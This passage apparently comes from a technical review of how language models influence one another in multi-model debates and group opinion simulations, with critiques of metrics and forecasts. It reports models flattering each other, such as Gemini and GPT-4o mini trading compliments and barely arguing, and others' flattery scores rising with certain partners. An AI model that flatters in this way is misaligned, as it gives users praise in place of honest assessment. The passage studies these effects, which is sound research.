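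Ko and Geiping write that mixed endpoints "usually fall between" the self-interaction regions. This is true in terms of pull, which was between 0 and 1 for at least 98% of each model's endpoints. But endpoints can still lie far from the line between those regions. Placing each endpoint on the line according to its known pull would still give an error of about 0.8 of the line's length. If all the movement were along the line, contraction would equal the sum of the two pulls, averaging about 90%, almost four times the measured figure.

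Most of the off-axis drift may be ordinary variation. When Ko and Geiping replaced each mixed endpoint with the same model's self-interaction endpoint on a different topic, off-axis drift was 0.75, compared with 0.82 for the real mixed debates. A model's self-interaction on the same topic is therefore a poor guide to where its mixed debate ends in directions other than the line.

They also did not use some pairs to predict others. A proper forecast for a pair would estimate each model's pull, or its carry-over, using only the other pairs. It would then have to be more accurate than the simplest baseline, which predicts that each model ends where it does in self-interaction.

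### Pull from noise alone

A more basic problem is that pull can be positive even if the partner has no influence. Suppose that A's endpoint on a given topic is a fixed point $a$ plus fresh noise in each run, whoever the partner is. The noise has variance $\sigma_A^2$, summed over all coordinates. B's endpoint varies around $b$ in the same way, with variance $\sigma_B^2$.

The movement $m_A - u_A$ is then the difference between two independent noise terms. The noise in $u_A$ enters this movement with a minus sign, and it enters the line $u_B - u_A$ with a minus sign too. When the formula multiplies the two, this shared noise contributes $\sigma_A^2$ on average, and everything else averages to zero. The expected pull is therefore about

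$$\alpha_A \approx \frac{\sigma_A^2}{|a-b|^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}.$$

If A happened to end unusually far from B in self-interaction, it will probably end closer next time, and the formula counts this as attraction.

If the squared distance between the fixed points is 0.4 and the noise variances are 0.1 for A and 0.3 for B, A has a pull of about 0.13 toward B, and B has a pull of about 0.38 toward A. A appears to dominate B by 0.25, but only because A's endpoints vary less. Two models with the same fixed point and equal noise would each seem to move halfway toward the other.

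Contraction does not have this bias, because without influence the distance between the two mixed endpoints would vary in the same way as the distance between the two self-interaction endpoints, and noise alone would not shrink it. The average contraction of 23.6% is therefore better evidence that the models affect each other. But part of it may occur because the final replies in a mixed debate belong to the same conversation, so they are likely to share a subject even if neither model has adopted the other's manner.

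### Which pulls are probably real

The appendices do not control for this bias. Their comparison with other topics covers only off-axis drift, and their confidence intervals come from resampling endpoints (for pull) or topics (for dominance), which does not remove a systematic bias.

Running A's self-interaction twice on each topic, with different seeds, would solve the problem. One run would supply the starting point of the movement and the other the start of the line, so the two points would no longer share noise. A simpler check is to replace the mixed debate with the second run, since any pull that then appears is due to noise. Ko and Geiping repeated selected self-interactions with three seeds, but only to check the end regions.

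The published spreads give a rough ceiling on the pull that noise alone could produce. Run-to-run noise should be no larger than a model's whole spread across topics, so the ceiling is about $1/S$. Gemini Flash has a pull of 0.54 and a ceiling of 0.25, so much of its movement is probably real. GPT-4.1 nano is also above its ceiling, with a pull of 0.67 against 0.55. The other five models are below theirs, so noise could in principle explain all of their pull.

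Noise should also make the model with the tighter end region look dominant, and that model did look dominant in 12 of the 17 listed pairs. The exceptions are Haiku over GPT-4o mini, Gemini and (barely) Qwen, and GPT-4o mini and Qwen over Gemini. Haiku's region is wider than those of its three partners here, so noise would have made Haiku look weaker. Its resistance is therefore probably real, unless its endpoints vary much less between runs than between topics.

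Averaging a model's endpoints over all 20 topics before calculating dominance would remove most of the noise. When Ko and Geiping did this as a side analysis, the direction of dominance changed in 7 of the 17 pairs. Averaging can also cancel real influences that differ between topics, but a ranking of models should not depend so much on whether the endpoints are averaged first. In a separate comparison, each model's influence on its partners averaged 0.36 when calculated from projections like those above, and 0.12 when calculated from plain distances. Haiku had the most influence by both methods.

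### Traits that pass between models

Changes in what the models write are easier to interpret. A judge model, GPT-OSS-20B, scored every turn for traits such as agreement, flattery and commenting on the conversation itself. Ko and Geiping took a model's average score with a given partner and subtracted its average score in self-interaction. Noise doesn't bias this difference, because the self-interaction score appears in it only once.

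Haiku comments on the conversation itself far more than the other models do. When it talked to itself, its average score for this trait was 0.33, compared with 0.12 for Qwen, the next highest. When other models talked to Haiku, their scores for the trait rose by 0.15 on average, and no other model raised its partners' scores by more than 0.04. Flattery scores rose by 0.08 to 0.12 in models that talked to Gemini Flash Lite, Qwen or GPT-4o mini.

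In one debate about banning phones, Haiku asked whether the two speakers had tested their consensus or were just reinforcing it. Gemini praised this as "a critical metacognitive insight" and began to analyse the conversation too. In a debate about school uniforms, Gemini and GPT-4o mini ended up exchanging compliments and barely arguing.

In these cases, the partner may be imitating Haiku, or it may just be staying on topic, since any relevant reply to a comment about the conversation is also a comment about the conversation. Replacing Haiku with another model halfway through would show whether the partner keeps the habit. If the carry-over is small, the partner should return to its usual style within a few turns.

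Two models can adopt a similar manner and still disagree on the topic. When the models rated their own stance on a five-point scale after each turn, Gemini, the GPT models and Qwen mostly moved toward neutral, while Grok kept its strong support.

### Groups that average their opinions

Sociologists and statisticians have long modelled how people in a group influence one another. In the DeGroot model, each member repeatedly replaces its opinion with a weighted average of its own opinion and those of its neighbours:

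$$x(t+1) = W x(t).$$

The vector $x$ holds everyone's opinions, and each row of $W$ holds the weights that one member gives those opinions. If information can travel between all members, the group converges on a weighted average of the starting opinions. The second-largest eigenvalue of $W$ determines how much disagreement remains after each round, and therefore how quickly disagreement halves.

*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) tested both predictions with groups of 20 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The copies discussed subjects such as Bitcoin, veganism and remote work for 80 rounds and saw only their neighbours' messages. The prompts told each copy how much weight to give its own view, so the researchers knew $W$ in advance and did not have to fit it.

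The halving times closely matched the theory, so the network predicted how fast members came to agree. But when final opinions were sorted into for, neutral and against, the DeGroot model was right 32% of the time, no better than the 33% expected by chance. Groups tended to turn against Bitcoin and in favour of veganism even when most members had started on the other side, so the language model's own bias largely determined what they agreed on.

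A model's biases can be mistaken for the influence of another model. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) warn that biases, including one toward a model's default stance, often obscure the effect of genuine interaction. If two models start far from a shared default and both drift toward it, they will seem to persuade each other.

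### Fitted rules on new runs

One remedy is to add the default to the equation, as Probine and colleagues did for groups of 30. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, applied the same idea to three copies of one model that diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms. Over five rounds, each copy saw its own previous answer and that of one other copy. Their rule is

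$$x(t+1) = x(t) + c\,\big(y(t) - x(t)\big) + \beta\,\big(b - x(t)\big),$$

where $x$ is a copy's probabilities for the possible diseases, $y$ is its neighbour's, and $b$ is a fixed "anchor" that the researchers estimate from the data. The copies needed something like an anchor because the probability of the correct disease sometimes rose above every copy's starting value, which averaging cannot produce.

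They fitted the rule to two runs of each case and predicted the changes in the third. The table gives $R^2$, which is negative if the predictions are worse than always guessing the average change.

| Model | Anchor rule, runs used for fitting | Anchor rule, new runs | Averaging only, new runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.61 | −0.94 | 0.13 |

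The fitted strength $\beta$ was almost the same in all three models, between 0.34 and 0.36, but only Llama's anchor was useful in a new run, and that run repeated a case from the fitting data. Regressing changes on levels produces an apparent pull even in pure noise, as it did for the equilibrium account of drift, so only the test on new runs shows which pull is useful.

Influence is even harder to measure in groups of different models. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 discuss for 20 rounds what kind of person "Noah" is. They then estimated how much weight each model gave the others. Under the DeGroot model, DeepSeek gave Qwen a weight of 0.76. The weight was 0 in a second discussion, where the prompts also included each model's first opinion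 and the equation had a term for it.

The fitted curves follow the discussions well, but the team did not test them on new discussions and used only one assignment of starting opinions. The weights therefore describe these two discussions and have not been shown to be stable properties of the models.

### Committees that drift apart

Single runs may be hard to forecast even with a good rule. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) studied committees of five models that debated policy choices for 20 rounds. With Qwen2.5 7B and greedy decoding on fixed hardware, exact repeats gave identical results. When the researchers reworded the scenario without changing its meaning, the committees' preferences gradually diverged, and their final decisions often did too.

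They measured how quickly runs separated by the slope of $\ln D(t)$ over rounds 3 to 20, where $D(t)$ is the average distance between runs. A positive slope suggests exponential growth, which is characteristic of chaos. In one health scenario, they repeated the same prompt at zero temperature through commercial interfaces, where outputs still vary slightly. The slope was 0.022 for five copies of GPT-4.1 mini and 0.095 for a committee of different models. At these rates, the distance grows over the 17 rounds by a factor of about 1.5 for the copies and 5 for the mixed committee. Giving the members roles raised the slope to 0.054 for the copies but lowered it to 0.052 for the mixed committee.

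But a positive slope could also come from each committee's preferences wandering at random. The distance between runs would then grow with the square root of time, and the same fit would give a slope of about 0.051. Only the mixed committee without roles had a slope clearly above this. In the Qwen experiment, repeated runs were identical, which rules out random wandering. But the reworded scenario was in the prompt in every round, so it influenced the whole run, whereas a test for chaos would change only the start.

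Shimao and colleagues say they have not proved chaos in the strict sense. Their results still limit how reliably anyone can forecast the decision, since a rewording that should not matter can change it. Shortening the record of earlier arguments from 15 to 3 reduced the slope in all four scenarios they tried, which suggests that the record helps small differences grow.

### Forecasts from single agents

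The most successful forecasts for groups come from measuring how one agent responds to different situations. Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) collected such measurements in *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* but did not use them to forecast. They had 140 copies of Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B debate in pairs whether a ship remains the same after all its parts are replaced. Groups came to agree with almost any statement they received, whether it said the ship was the same or different.

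The team also counted how often an agent moved toward its partner's opinion, for each combination of differing opinions. Mistral mostly accepted arguments in favour of the statement, while Llama accepted nearly every argument. These rates are one-step transition probabilities, so the team could have used them in a simulation to predict how opinions would change in a group with a new mix of starting opinions.

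Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, modeled groups of language models playing a naming game. In each round, two agents each choose one of two words and score points if they match. Each agent remembers its last few rounds. The researchers measured a model's probability of choosing each word for every possible memory. They then simulated large groups from these probabilities and derived an equation for the share of agents with each memory.

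An agent's first choice was a poor predictor of the group's eventual choice. Llama agents with an empty memory preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". In large enough groups, the same word won every time, as the equation predicted. The group size needed for this ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. The largest groups were simulated from the measured probabilities, but simulations closely matched real model conversations when the two were compared.

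Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, compared their forecasts with simulated groups of 1,000 model agents. Each agent, a copy of Mistral 7B, decided whether to share a political post after learning how many accounts it followed and how many of those had shared the post. They first measured one agent's probability of sharing for every combination of these two numbers, using 200 queries for each. From these probabilities they predicted how far a post would spread and how many initial sharers it needed to take off. The predictions closely matched the full simulations, apart from a slightly earlier spread for two of the four posts.

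The forecasts failed when they used only the proportion of accounts that had shared a post. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of 10 accounts had done so, but when 20 of 100 had, it shared with a probability between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. The state therefore had to include both numbers, which, along with the post, were all that differed between agents' prompts. Two models in a debate respond to a growing transcript, so forecasting the debate from single replies would first require a summary of that transcript that works as well as those two numbers.
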